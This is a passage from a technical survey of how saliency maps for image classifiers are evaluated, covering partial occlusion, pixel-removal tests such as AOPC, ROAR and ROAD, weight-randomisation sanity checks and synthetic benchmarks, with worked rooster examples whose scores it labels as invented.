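| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Keeping the sign helped in every case. The test favours signed maps, because a positive gradient means that slightly darkening the pixel lowers the score. An absolute map also ranks pixels highly when darkening them raises the score, and the two effects partly cancel. But turning a pixel black is a large change, so the result shows that the signs remained useful well beyond small changes to the image. Bilodeau and colleagues had found gradients little better than guessing for single pixels, but weak tendencies in thousands of pixels could still add up.

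Comparing classes had no measurable benefit here. Llorente and colleagues suspect that pure black and white fills are too extreme. Another possible reason is that the active and inactive maps run out of non-zero pixels after about half the image, so the curve stops falling.

Even a signed gradient doesn't show whether the occluder supports the class. A positive gradient on a black plank means that a lighter plank would raise the rooster score, but the score could still rise or fall if grass replaced the plank.

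The sign is easier to interpret in Grad-CAM because a zero in a feature map means the feature is absent. *Grad-CAM* proposes reversing the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class. An ordinary Grad-CAM map leaves these regions dark, so daisies that lower the rooster score would look the same as a plank that has no effect on it. The reversed map could highlight the daisies, but like any Grad-CAM map, it can also highlight regions the network doesn't use.

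### A procedure for one image

Changing the picture can separate these cases:

1. Choose the class to explain, compute its map, and record its score and the scores of its strongest rivals.
2. Replace the occluder with several fills, such as grey, black, noise and a blurred copy, and record the same scores each time.
3. If a picture of the same scene without the occluder exists, for example an earlier video frame, record the scores for that too.
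4. Mask the visible parts of the object and leave the occluder in place. Then mask both.
5. Compare the results with the map.

When no uncovered picture exists, a generative model can create one. *pix2gestalt* (2024) completes a partly hidden object and passes the result to CLIP for classification. But the completed part is a guess, so the new score shows how the network responds to a plausible bird, which may differ from the actual bird behind the flowers.

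The scores below are invented. A feed trough, a clump of daisies and a plank each hide the same part of the same rooster. Each cell gives the score for "rooster" and then the score for "daisy".

| Picture | Trough | Daisies | Plank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| Occluder replaced with grey | 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| Occluder replaced with black | 4.3, 2.0 | 4.3, 2.0 | 4.3, 2.0 |
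| Occluder replaced with noise | 3.6, 2.2 | 3.6, 2.2 | 3.6, 2.2 |
| Occluder blurred | 5.1, 2.0 | 3.5, 3.2 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| Whole bird uncovered | 7.0, 1.8 | 7.0, 1.8 | 7.0, 1.8 |
| Visible bird masked with grey | 3.1, 2.0 | 0.2, 4.6 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| Bird and occluder masked with grey | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0 |

The trough supports "rooster", since replacing it with any of the fills lowers the score by 0.9 to 2.4. With only the bird masked, the "rooster" score is still 3.1, compared with 1.0 when both are masked. If no other class scores higher, the network will classify a picture of a trough as "rooster", and the association is harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense.

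The daisies suppress "rooster" and support "daisy". Every fill raises the rooster score and lowers the daisy score, and the prediction changes from "daisy" to "rooster". Recording only the rooster score would miss most of the effect, because that score rises by at most 1.3 while the daisy score falls by up to 2.5.

The plank itself doesn't affect the rooster score, but uncovering the bird raises the score in all three columns, so a gradient map could mark all three occluders. A mark on the plank may reflect the hidden bird, feature leakage or noise, but it is not a sign that the network has learned to associate planks with roosters. If the map doesn't mark the trough, it fails to show a real dependence, perhaps because a unit is saturated.

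### Which conclusions depend on the fill

The fills themselves affect the score, so the plank seems to suppress the class if the fill is black (the score rises from 4.0 to 4.3) and to support it if the fill is noise (the score falls from 4.0 to 3.6), though it does neither. An effect smaller than the difference between fills, here 0.7, is therefore hard to interpret. By that standard, the daisies' effect on the rooster score is uncertain with noise or blur, but their effect on the daisy score is clear with every fill. The estimated size of an effect always depends on the fill. Blur tends to make it look small because a blurred trough still looks somewhat like a trough.

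Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by smooth strips of copied border pixels, which software had added at the top and bottom of the pictures to make them square. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the average aeroplane score the most of any replacement, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue less still. In two example pictures, sky blue raised the score slightly, so someone who tried only sky blue on those pictures would have concluded that the strips didn't matter.

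A grey fill has a similar weakness when the network responds to the occluder's pattern. Gijzen and colleagues' results suggest that replacing foliage with grey may raise the score just by removing a distraction. Testing the effect of the hidden part requires the uncovered picture.

Some tests need no fill. Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs of feeders without birds, and Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto an image of a car. For the rooster, one could photograph the trough alone or paste it into a picture of a different animal. If the rooster score rises there too, the trough supports the class, and that result doesn't depend on a choice of fill colour.

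## What can tests that remove or mask pixels establish?

Masking one occluder shows how much a network's output depends on it. To compare saliency methods, researchers mask many parts of each image in the order a map ranks them, then average the results over many images. If the map ranks pixels by their importance to the prediction, the network's score for that prediction should fall quickly. A map that ranks the occluder first will do badly on this test, even if it perfectly describes the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes.

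### Removing pixels in order of rank

The basic procedure is called pixel flipping:

1. Compute a saliency map, divide the image into patches and rank them.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a fill, run the network again and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next patch, leaving the earlier fills in place, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all images.

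In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, then for one image

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

A larger value means a faster fall.

*RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of that name, proposes two measures. *Deletion* removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the class-probability curve, where a smaller area is better. *Insertion* adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a larger area is better. The paper recommends both because they don't depend on human judgement. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts them to object detectors by measuring how similar the detector's output remains to the original detection.

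The rooster with four patches gives a short deletion curve. Its score is 2.5, of which the comb supplies 2 and the wattle 0.5. The flowers over the body supply nothing but have the highest sensitivity. Suppose that the fill contains no rooster features, so a masked patch adds nothing to the score:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average score | AOPC |
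|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity: flowers, comb, wattle, sky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| By contribution: comb, wattle, flowers, sky | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of all possible orders | 2.5 | 1.875 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The sensitivity ranking does only slightly better than chance. It does worse than the contribution ranking only because it puts the flowers first, and ranking the flowers below the wattle would make the two identical.

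### The comparison on 5,040 photographs

In the paper with the rooster, Samek and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with the first 5,040 images of a 2012 ImageNet collection. At each step they replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch with random values. The score fell much faster when they used layer-wise relevance propagation to choose the patches than when they used sensitivity. They show the result as curves and give no table of values.

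The 2015 comparison describes a similar experiment in more detail. Each patch covered 0.157% of the image, so the 100 steps replaced 15.7% of it, and Samek and colleagues repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of randomness. They used an older ImageNet network and added two collections of scene photographs, SUN397 and MIT Places. Relevance propagation performed best on all three image sets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than a random order.

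The rooster paper attributes the poor results to the property that its example illustrates, but the experiment doesn't test this. The 5,040 images were just the first in the collection, and the paper doesn't report separate results for photographs with occluders. Relevance propagation also performed better when the researchers deleted words from 4,154 newsgroup posts, where there is no occlusion. Missing evidence could still be part of the cause, since it can also make the gradient large on an empty street.

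Another possible cause is that the network's gradients are less reliable for images unlike those it trained on, as Samek and colleagues suggest. The same network classified both collections of scene photographs, but on MIT Places, whose images it had learned from, the sensitivity maps beat a random order, at least at first. Both collections show ordinary scenes, so the difference is less likely to come from how much of each scene is out of view.

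### Why partial occlusion upsets the test

Suppose flowers cover a tenth of the photograph, or about 64 patches. If a gradient map ranks all of them first, the first 64 of the 100 steps replace petals with noise. The petals looked no more like a rooster than the noise does, so the score hardly falls and the map gets a poor result. But high sensitivity to the petals does not imply that removing them would hurt the prediction.

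Samek and colleagues recognise the mismatch, writing that the gradient requires a change "in a very particular direction", whereas they were looking for regions where almost any change destroys the prediction. They chose random values as the fill for the same reason. They deny that the test favours relevance propagation, because the test doesn't use the conservation property. However, it does measure the output's value, which relevance propagation is designed to explain.

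An occluder that resembles a rival class can distort the test even more. In the earlier example with daisies, replacing them with grey raised the rooster score from 3 to 4 and lowered the daisy score from 4.5 to 2. If these were the only two classes, the probability of "rooster" would rise from 18% to 88%. A deletion curve that began with the daisies would therefore rise steeply at first, which would make the map's score much worse even though the map had highlighted the pixels with the largest effect on the prediction.

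If the model's score falls steeply when the top-ranked pixels are replaced, that is good evidence that those pixels support the prediction, at least with the fill used. If the score barely changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the map could be noise or could accurately measure something other than the effect of removing pixels.

One can reply that most users want the kind of answer that scores well on the test. Someone who suspects that the network associates yellow flowers with roosters wants to know whether the petals raised the score. Bright petals on the map would mislead that person even if the software computed the gradient correctly, so it is right to use the test as a reason to choose another method. This reply holds for users looking for shortcuts the network has learned, but not for those who want to know which changes would raise the score.

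### A test that would suit sensitivity

A fair test of sensitivity would change pixels slightly in the direction the gradient indicates and compare the new score with the predicted one. The single-pixel experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues come close to this, and the gradient did little better than guessing in them. It could therefore fail a fair test too.

For partial occlusion, an experimenter could photograph the same scene with and without the flowers, then copy patches from the clear picture into the other one in order of rank. A good sensitivity map should make the score rise quickly. In the example with four patches, uncovering the body adds 3 and uncovering the rest of the wattle adds 0.5:

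| Order of restoration | Start | 1 restored | 2 restored | 3 restored | 4 restored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity: flowers, comb, wattle, sky | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 5.1 |
| By contribution: comb, wattle, flowers, sky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.0 |

The sensitivity ranking now scores better, although the classifier and both maps are unchanged. The contribution ranking gives the flowers and the sky the same score of zero, so their order is arbitrary. With the sky ahead of the flowers, its average would be even worse, at 3.4.

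This test would also separate missing evidence from noise, since restoring a patch of sky would not raise the score. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and restoring a wing is a large one. The gradient may not predict its effect, especially if some of the units involved are saturated or inactive. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that used the same basic technique, evaluating maps by copying in pixels from a paired image.

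### The fill and the order of removal

The network probably never saw masked images in training. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that its output can therefore change enormously even when the removed pixels were unimportant. The size of the change depends on what replaces those pixels.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how the test's set-up affects comparisons between saliency methods. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank five saliency methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential patches were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first, in which case a good map should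 keep the score high for as long as possible.

These are the rankings of three of the methods in four cases, with the best first:

| Fill | Most influential removed first | Least influential removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from random training images | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, plain gradient | Relevance propagation, plain gradient, integrated gradients |
| Content painted by a diffusion model | Relevance propagation, plain gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, plain gradient |

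The plain gradient beats integrated gradients in two cases and loses in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote any method by choosing the set-up in which it does best.

They trace much of the disagreement to how severely the fill disrupts the network, which they measured by removing patches at random and averaging the network's confidence in the original class. If that average is 0.2, a perfect ranking can lower it by at most 0.2 when the most influential patches are removed first, but can raise it by up to 0.8 when they are removed last. Removing the most influential patches first therefore leaves little room to distinguish good maps from bad ones. With the fills that disrupted the network most, the random order even scored better than established methods.

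The choice of fill affected this average more than patch size, patch shape or the choice of network did. A person can't judge the effect by eye. Uniform patches covering much of the image lowered the confidence of one ResNet-50 but had little effect on another trained with a newer recipe.

The diffusion model's fills disturbed the networks least, but they could cause a new problem when the removed pixels belong to an occluder. If the model fills in the area where flowers hid part of a rooster, it may well paint the missing wing, and removing the flowers would then raise the rooster score. A gradient map that ranked the flowers first would therefore score worse on this test than it does when noise replaces the removed pixels.

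Blücher and colleagues recommend combining the two orders by subtracting the average score from removing the most influential pixels first from the average score from removing the least influential first. This reduced the number of rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. In the four-patch example, the combined measure is 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3 for sensitivity and 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3 for contribution. The sensitivity ranking still does worse because of the flowers, so the combined measure makes results more consistent but doesn't change what the test measures.

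Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of maps. In the experiments in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps did better on deletion and more diffuse maps did better on insertion. The paper attributes RISE's strong insertion scores to its diffuse maps. It argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image far from the network's training data.

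### Benchmarks from 2026

Kuturin and colleagues tested maps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They filled masked areas with blur and compared 17 maps with a random one. Twelve beat the random map on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight beat it on 60 fully generated images. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients beat it on both sets, while no variant of Grad-CAM beat it on either. Gradients can therefore find regions that affect a current detector's output. But masking methods did best, and the leading ones may have benefited from the fill, because one of them also works by blurring patches.

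The results were different for an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map beat the random one on those photographs. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced the blur with the average colour on this detector, the advantage of their own region-based methods over the random map changed sign, in one case from −0.76 to +2.36.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every one of those intervals included zero and a few images dominated the averages. The method that went to +2.36 beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images. The researchers did not repeat the check on the better detector. Still, the result shows that a benchmark with a single fill could easily have produced a winner.

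*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, masks random groups of pixels and correlates the total saliency of each group with the change in the output. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, with no statistical evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

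They limit this conclusion to the standard settings, but those settings may be part of the problem. Each group had 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, so masking one probably changed very little. They also took absolute values of all maps first, which mixes pixels that count against the class with pixels that support it.

Results on a second measure, which removes pixels in steps, depended on the network. The plain gradient scored 0.138 on ResNet-50, −0.050 on a standard vision transformer and 0.307 on MaxViT, a transformer that mixes local and global attention. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT. Nishankar and colleagues call the differences between methods on this measure inconclusive. Still, a good result on ResNet-50 evidently does not reliably predict how well a method will do on a transformer.

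Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They covered each of 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then correlated these changes with saliency maps for three versions of the medical model MedGemma. The correlation for integrated gradients was between −0.21 and −0.28, so patches with higher saliency tended to matter less when masked. Masking one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in several patches, but this alone would more likely weaken a correlation than make it negative.

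Insertion and deletion tests revealed little about these models. For the five that answer questions, the maps' scores differed from those of a random order by at most 0.024. A classifier trained specifically on X-rays had an insertion score of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this difference as a real effect because it was statistically significant, but it is no larger than the largest difference for the question-answering models.

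They also show how to check a fill by repeating the test with a second one. For CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, they used grey or blur to mask either the region a radiologist had marked or a random region of the same size. On one of two data sets, masking the marked region had a clearly larger effect, by 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur. Grey alone could have disturbed the model just by looking unnatural, so the agreement between the two fills makes the result more convincing.

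### Retraining after removal

If accuracy falls after masking, the network may have lost information it needed, or the masked images may simply look too unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate the two with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method.
2. Replace the same share of top-ranked pixels in every image.
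3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

The new network was trained on masked images, so they are no longer unfamiliar, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the ranking found informative pixels. On artificial data where the informative features were known, accuracy stayed level until the removal reached those features, after 75% of the inputs had gone. DiffROAR is a variant of this test.

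The lack of a drop in accuracy is less informative because, according to the paper, if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels did not lower accuracy when they were selected using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. The remaining 30% evidently held enough information for a new network, but that doesn't prove that the original network ignored the pixels the maps marked.

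*GANMEX* (2020) raises the related objection that ROAR tests a series of new networks, so its results reflect the data set more than the network the map is meant to explain. Suppose the occluders are yellow flowers that appear mostly in pictures of roosters, but the original network never learned to use them. A map that wrongly marked the flowers as important could still do well in ROAR, because removing them would deprive the new networks of a useful clue.

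### Information in the shape of the mask

Removing pixels can also leave information behind. If someone cuts the outline of a rooster out of a photograph and fills it with grey, the hole still has the shape of a rooster. A new network can learn to recognise that shape, and its accuracy will stay high even though the map marked exactly the right pixels.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that masks leak information about the class in practice. The paper describes training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which recorded which pixels had been removed but not their colours. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the masked images used in the evaluation. The paper concludes that this leak has distorted many earlier tests that use a fixed fill, including ROAR and the deletion and insertion tests in *RISE*.

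Its own test, ROAD, replaces the fixed colour with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This makes the edges of the mask harder to detect. Partial occlusion could produce an especially troublesome leak, because if a gradient map marks the petals covering a wing, the masked area may be shaped like a wing.

ROAD did not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, but it often improved the ROAR result. They trace this to a bias toward blurry masks. They found the bias on CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of birds, and it also appeared with ROAD.

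The 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment fits this finding. Grad-CAM did slightly better than a method with finer maps, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers smoothed the finer maps. Plain gradient maps are usually grainy, so their texture may explain some of their poor results in such tests. Blurring them could improve the results, but it would also spread brightness from the comb onto the neighboring petals.

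## What do tests with known answers and randomised networks add?

The results of removal tests depend on how the researcher alters the photograph. Localisation scores avoid this problem because they only compare the map with the position of the labelled object. In the *pointing game*, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. Other scores measure the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the object. Both kinds measure plausibility, since a person decides where the object is. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the object and not its surroundings, an assumption that *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* states explicitly.

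### Boxes, masks and the occluder

Many data sets mark each object with a rectangular box. A box around a partly hidden object usually contains part of whatever hides it. Suppose the box around the rooster fills 40% of the photograph. The visible bird takes up 18%, the flowers in front of the bird 12%, and straw the remaining 10%. The table shows where three maps put their brightness, and the scores that result from a box, an outline of the visible bird, and an outline of the whole bird that includes the hidden part:

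| Map | Visible bird | Flowers | Straw in the box | Outside the box | Box score | Visible-bird score | Whole-bird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the bird | 80% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Marks the flowers | 10% | 75% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| Uniform | 18% | 12% | 10% | 60% | 40% | 18% | 30% |

Only the outline of the visible bird distinguishes the first two maps. But a map that marked the straw instead of the flowers could get the same 10% as the second map. The occluder's share is therefore worth reporting separately and comparing with the occluder's area. In the second map, 75% of the brightness falls on 12% of the picture, about six times as much as in a uniform map.

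The paper on object detectors reports pointing-game results for both boxes and outlines. It used the detector YOLOv3 and the everyday photographs of MS-COCO, and compared two gradient methods with D-RISE, its own masking method. The last column divides the second score by the first, which gives the share of box hits that were also on the object:

| Method | Hits in the box | Hits on the object's outline | Box hits that were on the object |
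|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 80% |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 88% |

Nearly three in ten of the gradient peaks that fell inside the object's bounding box missed the object itself. The paper doesn't separate misses on occluders from misses on background, so the figures show how much scoring by bounding box overstates accuracy, but not how often the gradient peaks on an occluder. The gradient also did almost as well as D-RISE on the deletion test (0.046 and 0.044, where lower is better), although its peak was on the object far less often.

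Scoring a map against an object's outline can also penalise a faithful map. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers added a coloured dot to a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images. The detector learned the association, so a dot on empty background could make it report a hydrant. D-RISE correctly marked the dot, but a score based on the hydrant's outline would count that as an error because the dot isn't part of a hydrant. The same would happen with a feed trough in front of a rooster if the network had learned to rely on troughs.

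Researchers still use localisation scores as evidence of what a model depends on. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that adjusts the late layers of models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It works while the model runs, without retraining. To test whether the method made the movements depend more on the object the robot was supposed to handle, they summarised the predicted movements in a single number, computed its gradient with respect to each pixel, and measured the share of the gradient on the object. This share rose on all five parts of the LIBERO-PRO benchmark.

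That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the object's share of the gradient can rise when the gradient elsewhere shrinks, even if the gradient on the object doesn't grow. The score is defined only over a "task-object region", and the example pictures mark the objects with boxes. If the score used boxes too, it could count gradient on the robot's gripper as gradient on the object, since the gripper tends to cover the object it is grasping.

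Zhao and colleagues' masking experiment is more convincing. They replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured how much the model's internal state near the output changed. The change was 5.6% of the state's size without their method and 8.7% with it. Both changes were nearly twice those from masking a similar area of background or the same number of scattered pixels.

### Replacing the trained weights

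A saliency map can look convincing just because it follows the outlines in the photograph. An edge detector does this too, without using a network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the map again.
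3. Continue with the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, until no trained weights remain.
4. After each replacement, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

If the map stays the same as the network's weights are randomised, it can't show what the network learned. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

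The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The maps from these last two methods hardly changed, no matter how many layers of the network were randomised.

The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept the signs of their values. With signs kept, the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, were randomised. With absolute values, the maps remained similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input, which is the same for every network. White petals on a dark background could therefore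 stay bright in such a map whatever the network had learned.

In a small demonstration in his course notes *Saliency Maps* (2026), Kris Sankaran replaced the weights of a ResNet-18 in stages and computed integrated gradients for a photograph of a cockatoo. After the first replacement, the cockatoo disappeared from the map, but the absolute integrated gradients still had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the original ones. The correlation was 0.51 after he had replaced the weights of every convolutional layer. A map can therefore remain moderately correlated with the original even when a viewer no longer recognises the object.

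### Criticism and repairs

A larger change does not mean a better map. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of pure noise get excellent results in this test. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero on average, so the similarity is close to zero when the variances are large compared with $C_2$. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's success.

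Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising weights changes a network less than one might expect. When the top layers are randomised, the lower layers are still intact, and their strongest activations tend to keep the most influence. Suppose one group of activations is five times as strong as another group of the same size. By their theorem, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

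They accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but they would use the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld raise a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They argue that the tasks in the original experiments confound the results, so the choice of task can make a method appear insensitive to the network.

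Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two revised versions of the MPRT, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. *Smooth MPRT* averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the influence of noise. *Efficient MPRT* measures how much more complex the map becomes after all the weights have been replaced, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel. It therefore needs neither a similarity measure nor an order of layers. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

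### Why passing does not clear the occluder

The four-patch rooster classifier shows why a method can pass the randomisation test and still highlight the flowers. Its squared sensitivities for the comb, wattle, covered body and sky are 4, 1, 9 and 0. If random weights of 0.5, −3, 2 and −1 replace the trained ones, the squared sensitivities become 0.25, 9, 4 and 1, and their rank correlation with the original ones is zero. The gradient therefore passes the test, even though the trained network's map is brightest at the flowers over the body.

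The test shows only that the map depends on the weights, and the sensitivity behind the flowers also comes from the weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes dependence on the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The two repaired versions of the test have the same limitation, because neither checks where the map is bright.

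Randomised networks could still help explain why an occluder stands out in a saliency map. If the petals stood out just as much in the maps of many random networks, the likely cause would be their colour or edges. If they stood out only in the trained network's map, the cause would be something the network had learned, which could be a detector for the hidden wing, feature leakage or a real association between flowers and roosters.

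### Grids with disconnected images

In a test with a known answer, the researcher knows which parts of the picture can affect the output. BlockMNIST and the network with an unseen band are both tests of this kind. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses pictures made of four photographs in a two-by-two grid. A map for the class of one photograph should be bright only in that photograph's cell. The score is the share of the map's positive values that fall in that cell, so a uniform map scores 25%.

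But an ordinary network processes the whole grid and may use features from several cells. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the score of the breed in the other, so a mark in the "wrong" cell may be faithful to what the network used. In a stricter version called DiFull, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier at the end, so no other cell could influence the score. They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right cell to catch methods that mark a class's features wherever they occur.

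They tested VGG11 and ResNet-18 on photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps for each method and version of the test. The results, which they give as plots, differed sharply between the two versions:

| Method | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods, at the pixels | Positive values almost as likely outside the correct cell as inside | Nearly perfect |
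| Grad-CAM, at the last layer | Good | Marked both photographs of the repeated class |
| Masking with a sliding square, at the pixels | Weaker than at later layers | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

The gradient gets a near-perfect result on DiFull because it is, by definition, exactly zero for pixels that cannot affect the score. This guarantee doesn't help with the rooster photograph, where the flowers can affect the score. If that photograph were the target cell in a DiFull grid, every positive mark on the flowers would count as correct. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether marks inside the target cell are right.

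Grad-CAM led on the ordinary grid partly because its task was easier. Grad-CAM explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while a pixel-level gradient explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at that layer, both located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM.

Blurring the maps with a window 257 pixels wide also helped. On VGG11, integrated gradients at the pixels then outperformed Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. The whole grid was only 448 pixels wide, so maps blurred this much can show the correct quarter of a grid but not much finer detail.

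### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of artificial birds, so they could remove a part such as the beak or a wing and render the picture again. They estimated the part's importance from the change in the network's output and compared this estimate with the explanations. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

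Rendering the picture again avoids the grey hole that ordinary masking leaves. This would also suit a test of partial occlusion, since an experimenter could render the same bird without flowers, with flowers in front of its wing, and with flowers beside it. However, a network trained on artificial birds might respond to occluders differently from one trained on photographs.

### Logical data sets

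Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, replaced pictures with short rows of numbers whose class follows from a logical rule. The rules combine AND, OR and XOR (here, true when exactly one input is true). Most of the data sets also include inputs that never affect the answer. The researchers compared 14 methods on 21 such data sets, using small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on networks that classified every test example correctly.

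They recorded how often at least one input that the rule needed got a lower score than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. These are some of the averages, with both classes weighted equally:

| Method | Examples with a needed input below an irrelevant one |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 46.0% |
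| Grad-CAM | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.4% |

Even the best method made this error in about a quarter of the examples, although Schwenke and Atzmueller treated negative scores in the way that suited each method best. They did not test the plain gradient. Rules with XOR were difficult for every method. They suspect that such rules are rare in image recognition, so the error rates may not carry over to photographs.

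The standard is also strict, because one noisy irrelevant input is enough to fail it. Schwenke and Atzmueller concede that a network can give the right class every time while its numerical output shifts slightly with an irrelevant input. Some apparent errors may therefore describe the network faithfully.

Whether a mark on an occluder is an error can depend on which answer the map explains. Suppose a classifier follows the AND rule and answers "rooster" only if it detects both a comb and a body. If flowers hide the body, it answers "no rooster". The missing body is enough to explain that answer, so a map that marked the flowers would point to the right place. The same mark would be misleading in a map that explained the answer "rooster".

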